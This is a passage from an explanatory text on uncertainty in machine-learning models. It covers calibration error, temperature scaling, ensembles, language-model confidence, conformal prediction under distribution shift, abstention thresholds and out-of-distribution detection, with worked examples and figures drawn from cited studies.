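Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons not to read a model's confidence scores as probabilities. First, models are trained to produce correct outputs. Training does penalise confident mistakes on the training data, but this need not make a score of 99.9% more reliable than one of 95%. Second, the scores for the possible answers must add up to 1, so the model cannot reject them all. A model that reads handwritten postcodes must still divide its confidence among the ten digits when a squashed insect covers the page. Adding an eleventh answer for everything else rarely helps, because developers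 don't have data that represent everything else.

### Measuring calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if about 80% of the outputs given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To check this, the developer runs the model on test data, groups the outputs by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. For a road-sign model and 1,000 test images, the result might be:

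| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Above 90% | 700 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one figure:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of outputs in the group) × (gap)

In this example, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. The model is overconfident in every group.

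The ECE depends on how the developer groups the outputs, and it comes out too high when the groups are small. If a group contains 20 outputs at 80% confidence, the share of correct outputs will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Opposite errors can also cancel out within a group. Suppose half the images at 80% confidence show daytime scenes, of which the model gets 95% right, and half show night scenes, of which it gets 65% right. The model is right on 80% of the group, so the gap is zero, even though its confidence is too low for daytime scenes and too high for night scenes. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation for each condition on the map from the previous section that has enough images.

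### Calibrated scores that are useless

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients deteriorate overnight, and a model assigns every patient a risk of 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a nurse decide whom to check first. A second model assigns a risk of 50% to 100 patients out of 1,000 and 5.6% to the other 900, and 50 patients in each group deteriorate. This model is also calibrated, and it is far more useful because the nurse can check the 100 high-risk patients first.

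The ECE is zero for both models, so the developer needs another measure to tell them apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is 0.090 for the first model and 0.072 for the second, and lower is better. The AUC also differs between the models, because it depends on how each model ranks the patients.

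The reverse fault is also common. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease (CKD). One of them, a logistic regression, ranked the 61 test patients perfectly (an AUC of 1), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.345. Its probabilities were so inaccurate that it classified most of the healthy patients as ill.

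### Temperature scaling

If a model ranks its outputs well but is overconfident, the developer can often correct the scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before the conversion to confidence, which is the same calculation that changes the randomness of a language model's text. In terms of the original confidences p, the result is

New confidence in answer k = p_k^(1/T) / sum over all answers j of p_j^(1/T)

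Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of each confidence and rescales the results to sum to 100%. Confidences of 90%, 9% and 1% become 70%, 22% and 7%. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct answers in a held-out set as probable as possible. The order of the answers never changes, so the model's error rate stays the same.

A single T can't correct a model that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day, because it moves all the scores in the same direction. More flexible methods exist, but they can increase the error. Eniolade tried isotonic regression, which replaces the scores using a step function that never decreases, and it lowered the logistic regression's ECE from 0.345 to 0.022. Platt scaling, another common method, fits an S-shaped curve. It raised the error of a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) from 0.031 to 0.307. Both results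 are imprecise because Eniolade fitted the corrections on 60 patients and tested them on 61, but a tenfold increase is still a good reason to check any correction on cases that weren't used to fit it.

### Reading uncertainty from disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually on the same data with different random seeds. Developers use the average of the models' scores as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. For a clear image of a stop sign, five models might give "stop" 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. For a sign half covered by snow, the same models might give 20%, 40%, 70%, 75% and 95%, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

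Ensembles work when the training data determine what all the models do on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ on unfamiliar ones. Rudner and Toner report that ensembles often give good uncertainty estimates in practice. In a large 2019 comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that ensembles generally gave better confidence scores than other methods as the test data moved away from the training data, and that about five models could be enough. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary test data but fell behind when the data shifted.

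More recent comparisons are less favourable. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites two benchmark studies in which no elaborate method consistently beat the confidence score of a single network across a range of tasks. Since an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run, a developer should compare it with a single model on the task at hand. To do this, the developer can sort the test cases from most to least uncertain by each measure and see which one places more of the errors near the top.

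Rudner and Toner also warn that all the models may agree on the same wrong answer, which would create false confidence. The proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes a case where such agreement is certain to develop. It uses the hidden coin that decides all the night answers, though each answer has a 10% chance of differing from the coin. Networks trained on many simulated problems of this kind, each with its own coin, learn that 50% is the best prediction for a night they have no data on. Once they have all learned this, they agree completely.

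In an experiment with eight small networks, the measure of disagreement fell from 0.231 after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Young points out that recalibration can't help, because a model that predicts 50% here passes every calibration check. A user would still see from the 50% that the answer was uncertain, but would no longer have evidence that a few night examples would settle it.

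Disagreement can also be too large. For linear models with more parameters than training examples, Young proves that the variance between ensemble members is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting values. Doubling that scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even though the data are the same. The proofs show that the size of the disagreement has no fixed meaning, but they don't establish how wrong a particular ensemble is, because ensembles of large networks fall somewhere between these two idealised cases.

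Another criticism concerns models that predict a number along with an estimate of its noise. In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman show that such models mistake their own bias for noise. A model learns the noise from the differences between its predictions and the observed values, so

Learned noise = true noise + (systematic error of the prediction)²

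If the true noise variance is 1 and the prediction is consistently 3 too low, the model estimates a variance of 10. The researchers demonstrate this on an invented curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, so it estimated high noise on the left, and its members hardly disagreed because they all made the same error. A developer who trusted these estimates would conclude that more data or a better model could not help on the left, where they would help most.

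Training the members of an ensemble with different random seeds, but on the same data, leaves out part of the variance. The members all learn from the same records, so their disagreement can't reflect how different the models would be if the developer had collected other records. Training each member on a different resample of the data captures some of this variance, but not the bias the members share.

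These criticisms don't rule out using an ensemble to choose which outputs to review. For that, its members only have to disagree more where errors are more common, and a developer can test whether they do. The criticisms are much more serious when someone uses disagreement to decide whether to buy more data.

### The confidence of language models

The probability a language model assigns to a text differs from the probability that the text is true. Rudner and Toner give the example of asking a model for the capital of France. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct, and the model divides its probability among them. A low probability for one wording may therefore mean only that there are many other ways to word the same answer.

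Developers can avoid this problem with multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model's calibration error on such questions was 0.007 after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The error was 0.074 after the later stages, which turned the model into an assistant. The usual training for helpfulness can thus make well-calibrated confidence scores less reliable.

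For open questions, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested the leading models of early 2025 this way on about 2,500 very hard academic questions. Most of the models answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 points. These models are now old, and the result exaggerates their overconfidence on ordinary questions, because the set excluded questions that existing models could answer. But a well-calibrated model would still have reported low confidence on this set.

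Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers have the same meaning. If seven out of ten answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. The method requires a temperature above zero. It has the same weakness as an ensemble, since a model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring of tests encourages confident errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, then

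Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. At p = 0.6, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At p = 0.8, it is 0.2, so the model should answer.

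OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini does slightly better under the usual scoring, even though it makes almost three times as many mistakes as the other model. This supports the claim that common tests favour guessing, but it doesn't show how many of a model's errors result from this, since the two models also differ in other ways. Kalai and colleagues trace some of the errors to the first stage of training, where a fact that occurs only once in the text gives the model little to learn from. The proposed scoring would also do little for a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

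### Split conformal prediction

All the methods so far produce a number that may be inaccurate. Conformal prediction instead produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses, called the coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model and needs a set of labelled cases that weren't used to train it.

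Suppose the developer has 99 such calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. For each case, the developer subtracts the model's confidence in the true answer from 1. The resulting score is higher when the model had less confidence in the true answer. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) uses this score as its introductory example. Developers can use other scores, such as the total confidence of all answers from the most probable down to the true one.

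The developer then sorts the 99 scores and takes the one at this rank, rounded up:

Rank = (number of calibration cases + 1) × target coverage

With 99 cases, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. For every new input, the prediction set contains each answer whose score is at most 0.85, which means a confidence of at least 15%. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. If the model assigns 55% to "30", 30% to "50" and 10% to "80", the set is {30, 50}. If it assigns 97% to "30" for a clear image, the set is {30}.

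The threshold gives the right coverage if the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%, though the probability can be higher if scores are tied. This holds even if the model is poor or its confidence scores are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

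With fewer than nine calibration cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of cases, so only a set containing every possible answer is guaranteed 90% coverage. With 99 cases, the guarantee holds, but only on average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. For any one sample, coverage in later use will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu note that a user who asks for 90% may in practice get closer to 85%.

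Full conformal prediction reduces this variation by using all the labelled cases for both fitting and calibration, but it refits the model for every possible answer to every new input. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu make the method practical for images by discarding unlikely answers first and updating only a simple final layer. With 1,000 possible answers, this takes about 30 milliseconds per image.

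### Coverage on average and coverage where it matters

Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall can still miss the right answer more than half the time in some conditions. Suppose the sets contain the right sign in 95% of day images and 45% of night images. If 90% of the calibration images show daytime scenes, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the target. Coverage drops to 70% for a haulage company that drives half its miles at night.

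Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in a dataset of skin images with seven diagnoses. The prediction sets met the overall target only because they contained the true diagnosis more often than the target required for harmless moles, the most frequent diagnosis. Coverage was below the target for the other six diagnoses, including melanoma, the most dangerous one to miss.

Developers generally can't obtain a guarantee for each individual input from a finite sample unless they accept trivially large prediction sets or make strong assumptions about the data, according to proofs cited in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026). They can obtain a guarantee for each of a few groups, for example by calculating separate thresholds for day and night, each from its own calibration cases. This soon requires a lot of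 data, as Mehrtens and colleagues point out, because every combination of, say, diagnosis, sex and skin colour needs its own sample, and the rare combinations are the hardest to collect.

Prediction sets are also less informative when there are few possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the only sets that say anything definite contain a single answer, and the coverage doesn't control how often these are right. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90%:

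| Sets | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct | 80% | 0% |
| One answer, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers | 10% | 90% |

In possibility B, every definite answer is wrong. A real model is unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows why 90% coverage doesn't mean that 90% of definite answers are correct.

### What happens when the cases change

The guarantee requires operational cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and most kinds of distribution shift break this condition. The resulting loss can be anything from negligible to almost total, as Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found with business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Models had to predict eight details of orders in a supply chain. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on the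 first half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on the second half and on records from after July. The table gives averages over 50 training runs with a target of 90%:

| Detail to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
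| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

On the three worst tasks, the prediction sets became smaller as coverage fell sharply, so the model would have appeared more confident to a user. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage each task lost.

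At least two of the worst models relied most heavily on the sales document number, but only about 2% of these numbers occurred in both the training and the test records. This is partly a modelling mistake, since a careful developer would probably have left the number out. The pandemic may have worsened the mistake's effects. In a similar test on records from 2018 and 2019, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller.

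Lee proposes measuring what share of a model's total reliance on its inputs falls on the most important one. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The check takes little work and needs no data from the new period, but Lee calls the suggested limit of 40% exploratory. The sales office model exceeded that limit but lost no coverage. The correlation was much weaker for other kinds of model, at 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests (averages of many decision trees).

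Eniolade's kidney study produced a similar collapse. Eniolade built five models with data from 400 patients at a hospital in India, and four reached the 90% coverage target on test patients from the same data. When Eniolade applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage fell from 0.967 for both XGBoost and a random forest to 0.227 and 0.206, respectively. Calibration error, which had been at most 0.022 after correction, rose to between 0.68 and 0.76.

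Eniolade calls this a stress test, not a proper external validation. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so they were filled in for every patient with typical values from the Indian data. Only 23.7% of the Boston patients had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data. The logistic regression always gave a single answer in Boston, and its coverage was 23.7%, exactly what a model would get by calling every patient ill. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much coverage a sensible transfer would lose. It does illustrate that the procedure gives no error message when its assumption is badly wrong. The only sign of trouble was that the prediction sets were empty for more than half the patients with XGBoost and about a fifth with the random forest.

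Mehrtens and colleagues studied a milder, more typical shift. They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, calibrated them on 1,000 images, and applied them to images from two other clinics, where coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell when they used images from the original clinics but changed the proportion that contained tumours, so keeping the same scanner and laboratory is not enough to preserve the guarantee.

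### Repairs and what they cost

If the developer knows how the proportions have changed, weighting can restore the coverage. For the haulage company, the developer gives each daytime calibration image a weight of 0.56 and each night image a weight of 5, the same weights that corrected the error rate. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases. The prediction sets grow only as much as the harder mixture requires. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that hospitals can do the same with the frequency of a disease if they know it from past records.

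As with training data, weighting by inputs can't supply missing conditions, and it works only if the relation between input and answer stays the same. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, point out that this relation may change when a sensor or the appearance of objects changes. For example, if a grey blur in the old camera's images was usually a lorry, the same blur in a new camera's images may usually be a bridge.

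Other methods use new inputs without their correct answers. Siahkali and colleagues compared several of them on photographs of ten kinds of object, which they altered in appearance and covered with noise. The target coverage was 80%:

| Method | Coverage, medium noise | Answers per set | Coverage, strong noise | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52% | 0.9 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Treat the model's outputs as correct answers | 49% | 0.8 | 29% | 0.8 |
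| The same, with random answers where the model is uncertain | 91% | 3.8 | 78% | 4.8 |
| Rescale scores by the model's uncertainty (ECP) | 61% | 1.2 | 39% | 1.2 |
| Rescale scores by how unfamiliar the image is (WQLCP) | 95% | 5.0 | 85% | 5.8 |
| Recalibrate on correctly labelled new images | 80% | 2.3 | 80% | 5.1 |

Treating the model's outputs as correct makes matters slightly worse, because the model then seems to make no mistakes and the threshold drops. Using random answers raises the threshold again. Siahkali and colleagues propose this method and prove that its coverage is never lower than with the model's outputs alone, but they can't guarantee that it reaches the target. On handwritten digits with the strongest noise, the coverage was only 53%. Where the method reaches the target, it often overshoots. On a set with 100 kinds of object and light noise, it gave 15 answers per image,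 while recalibration needed fewer than six.

Recalibration on labelled local cases requires no knowledge of the shift. The developer repeats the split conformal procedure with cases from the new setting, and the guarantee applies there as long as later cases resemble them. In the tissue study, 1,000 images from the new clinics were enough to restore the coverage. The sets then reflect how well the model really works, so they can be large if it works poorly. Under strong noise, the sets in the bottom row of the table contain half of all possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether the labelled cases would be more useful as training data.

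Recalibration restores coverage only on average. Zhou and colleagues studied mixtures in which 90% of cases resembled the training data and 10% did not. Ordinary recalibration brought overall coverage to 90%, but coverage remained too low on cases where the model was unreliable. Temperature scaling had the same problem. Their method uses part of the local sample to train a second, simpler model that predicts whether the first will be right. The method can then set separate thresholds for inputs where the first model seems reliable and those where it doesn't.

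On tissue images from two hospitals, with 200 to 2,000 local cases, this raised coverage of the unreliable cases while keeping the average set about as small as with ordinary recalibration. Retraining the original model on the same local cases produced unnecessarily large sets. The guarantee for the unreliable cases weakens as the second model sorts more inputs into the wrong group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good second model is hard to train from very few cases, especially since the method must divide them between training and calibration.

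Adaptive methods keep adjusting the threshold during operation. In adaptive conformal inference, the developer starts with a permitted miss rate, such as 10%, and corrects it after every case:

New rate = old rate + step × (target miss rate − 1 if the set missed the answer, or 0 if it did not)

With a step of 0.01 and a starting rate of 10%, a miss lowers the rate to 9.1%, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it to 10.1%. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so over a long period the sets miss about 10% of the answers, however the cases change. Coverage may still be poor for a while after a sudden change.

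Lee tried this on the supply-chain models. It raised the coverage by 72 percentage points for the sales group, 60 for payment terms and 48 for the shipping condition. But the sets for the sales group grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, so a clerk would have had to choose from at least 340 names. Only the shipping condition's sets remained usable, each containing about 30% of the 45 possible answers. In a single run, retraining every three months raised the sales group's coverage only from 0% to 2.2%.

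An adaptive method also needs the correct answer soon after each output. A company finds out within days which payment terms an order had, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis, and a car receives no correction when it misreads a sign. For the hospital and the car, the developer needs labelled cases from each condition, collected before deployment and again whenever something changes.

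## Deciding when the model should withhold an output

A model that fails in some conditions can still be useful if the system withholds its outputs in those conditions. In each situation, the system can let the model answer, have it abstain (give no output), or hand the decision to a person or a simpler system. Developers have to choose between these options before deployment because there may be no time to do so during use, for example when a car is approaching a junction.

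For the road-sign model whose conditions the developer mapped earlier, the rules might look like this:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Daytime, high confidence | Show the recognised speed limit |
| Daytime, low confidence | Abstain and wait for the next image |
| Daytime, low confidence for more than two seconds | Use the speed limit stored in the navigation map |
| Night, snow or a camera fault | Turn recognition off and tell the driver |

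Abstaining is safe only if a person or another system then takes over the task. If the No Entry sign detector abstains without alerting the crew, the result is the same as a missed sign.

Developers also need to check that the rules don't contradict each other. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used simulated runs to refine the limits for a self-parking car. For the same light, fog and sun, one of their published rules excludes all speeds above 43.8 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.6 km/h if there is little rain. Under those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather is excluded by the first rule and permitted by the second.

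### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the most probable answer has a probability of p, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper if c is less than 1 − p, so the rule is

Abstain if the highest probability is below 1 − c

With c = 0.1, one mistake carries the same loss as ten abstentions, and the threshold for answering is 90%. An answer with a 97% probability of being correct has an expected loss of 0.03, so the model should give it. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining, so the model should withhold the answer.

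In the hospital example from the first section, 800 patients had a 2% risk of deteriorating and 200 had a 40% risk. The best possible model made 96 mistakes when it had to answer for everyone. With c = 0.1, it should abstain on the 200 unclear cases, because its best answer there has only a 60% chance of being right. The total loss then falls from 96 to 36, with 16 from the remaining mistakes and 20 from the abstentions. With c = 0.5, abstaining on those patients would add 100 to the loss and prevent only 80 mistakes, so the model should answer.

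The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who assigned costs to errors and rejections in a character recognition system (Chow, 1957). *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which c can differ between inputs. For example, a hospital might set c at 0.1 during the day and 0.3 at night, when few doctors are on duty, which would lower the night threshold to 70%.

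For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.1, the model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 90%, answers "no" when it is below 10%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the developer only needs to know which side of each threshold the true probability is on. Probabilities of 93% and 99%, for example, lead to the same decision.

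But the model's scores may put an output on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A model that is overconfident only when it answers "50" might need a threshold of 97% for that answer and 90% for all others.

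### Error rate against answer rate

Developers often can't quantify the harm of an abstention. They can instead plot the error rate on answered inputs against the answer rate, the share of inputs that the model answers. The top three rows of this table come from the 1,000 test images in the previous section's calibration example. The bottom row assumes that 400 of the outputs have confidence above 98% and that 12 of these are wrong.

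| Confidence threshold | Answer rate | Mistakes | Error rate on answered images | Total cost if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 161 | 16.1% | 161 |
| 70% | 90% | 116 | 12.9% | 126 |
| 90% | 70% | 56 | 8.0% | 86 |
| 98% | 40% | 12 | 3.0% | 72 |

Chow's rule would set the threshold at 90%, but 98% has a lower total cost because the model is overconfident. Of the 300 outputs with a confidence between 90% and 98%, it gets 44 wrong, or about 15%. This is above the 10% error rate at which abstaining and answering cost the same, so abstaining on these outputs lowers the total cost.

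The curve falls only if wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than correct ones. Rejecting images at random would reduce the answer rate and leave the error rate unchanged, so any proposed score has to do better than random rejection.

To choose a threshold, the developer compares candidates on validation data and then measures the chosen one on fresh test data. The test set has to be large enough that sufficient answers remain after the model abstains. If the model makes 12 mistakes in 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%, so the test doesn't quite establish that the rate is below 5%.

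A model can abstain much more often for one group than for another. Suppose a skin-disease model abstains for 90 of 900 patients with lighter skin and for 60 of 100 patients with darker skin. The overall answer rate is 85%, but most patients with darker skin get no answer and have to wait for a specialist. A lower threshold for that group would give more of them an answer but also lead to more mistakes. If the model is instead overconfident about a group, the threshold lets through most of its mistakes on that group. Developers should therefore report the answer rate and the error rate for each group.

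### Three checks while the model is running

Confidence scores are best suited to detecting ambiguous inputs, for which similar training examples had different answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting these inputs (ambiguity rejection) from rejecting inputs unlike the training data (novelty rejection). A model can be very confident about an unfamiliar input, so a confidence check alone may fail to detect it.

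Developers can combine three kinds of check. A confidence check withholds outputs with low scores, such as the reading of a blurred sign that could be "30" or "80". An ODD check compares sensor readings with the stated operating conditions, which in the parking example include limits for light, rain, fog and speed. A familiarity check, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, compares the input with the development data. Only this check is designed to detect a new type of sign on a clear day, though it may miss it.

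The ODD check is the easiest to verify, because it consists of written rules, but it can cover only conditions that a sensor measures.

### The checks compared on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared these kinds of check on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small network on synthetic images of 22 runways, chose its settings with images of five more, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, outlined it too loosely or marked something else as a runway.

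Their ODD check tested whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for a normal approach. It couldn't check the weather because the dataset didn't record it. The familiarity check measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data. This method follows *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025).

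The last check recorded the range of values in the model's final layer when the model was right on training images, and rejected outputs whose values fell outside that range. This check is not a confidence threshold, though Dario and colleagues put the two in the same category. The model had already applied a confidence threshold, discarding detections below 69.5%.

The last two columns below follow from the published figures, and the other percentages are shares of all images:

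| Checks used | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Answer rate | Error rate on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and internal values | 7.4% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

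The three checks together caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate on answered images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and adding the familiarity check to the other two didn't lower it. These results weaken Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the checks complement each other, which they draw from the share of errors caught and the fact that the separate gains almost added up.

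The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD check. Outside the ODD, the system has to reject an image even if the output would have been correct, because nobody has established that the model works there.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images and left the position data unchanged, so the ODD check could not detect the difference. These are three of the 15 results, again as shares of all images:

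| Alteration | Model wrong | Familiarity check: errors caught | Familiarity check: correct outputs rejected | Internal check: errors caught | Internal check: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

With strong noise, the familiarity check rejected every image, which is reasonable because the model was wrong on four out of five. The internal check missed almost all the errors, perhaps because the noise disturbed the values it relies on. In medium fog, the familiarity check rejected 79% of the images, but the model was wrong on 29% of the rest, slightly above its error rate without the check. Frosted blur hardly changed the four properties, so most of the errors went undetected.

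The familiarity check in this study was deliberately simple, and a better one might be much more effective. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of correct outputs too great for a safety-critical system.

### How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of familiar inputs, such as 5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of methods, most of which use one of a few ideas.

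Distance methods turn the input into an embedding and measure how far it is from the embeddings of the training examples. The simplest ones use the distance to the nearest examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the centre of the data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction, so a deviation of 10 is suspicious for a property that normally varies by 1 but not for one that varies by 20.

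Reconstruction methods train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images. The network was not trained on unfamiliar images, so it should rebuild them badly, and the difference between the original and the copy is used to score how unfamiliar an image is. Hodge and colleagues report that these methods are less accurate for inputs at the edge of the familiar range.

Output methods use the model's own raw scores. A low maximum confidence is the oldest sign of an unfamiliar input, but converting raw scores to confidences discards their overall size. For a model with two possible answers, raw scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do raw scores of 5 and 0. The energy score keeps the difference:

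Energy = −ln(sum over all answers k of e^(z_k))

The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −5 for the second. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so a detector can flag the second pair even though the confidence is the same in both cases.

More elaborate scores are not reliably better. In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, no output method was best for every dataset and model, but maximum confidence did best overall. In another study, 20 detectors performed clearly worse when the models were trained with unreliable labels, and many could not tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that the model had misclassified.

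Detectors are also much worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. One large image-and-text model in the review detected such inputs with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes. A developer who knows which classes to expect can collect examples of them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect inputs nobody anticipated.

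### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **5,090** | **94,910** | **100,000** |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. Catching every unfamiliar input would barely raise that share. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of familiar inputs instead of 5%, almost half its alarms would be correct.

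A detector of unfamiliar inputs can have an excellent AUC on a benchmark and still give mostly false alarms when those inputs are rare. AUC, a common measure of detectors, doesn't depend on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

A system that receives a stream of images could raise an alarm only after three flagged images in a row. If the flags were independent, the detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar scenes, and 87% of its alarms would be right. But flags on successive images are seldom independent, so the developer has to measure these rates on real sequences.

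An alarm that correctly identifies an unfamiliar input may still be unnecessary, because the model may handle that input well. It is more dangerous when the model gets a familiar input wrong and no alarm is raised. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector using the known labels of 27 unfamiliar datasets. In most cases, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because they occurred on familiar inputs.

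### No detector works for every unfamiliar input

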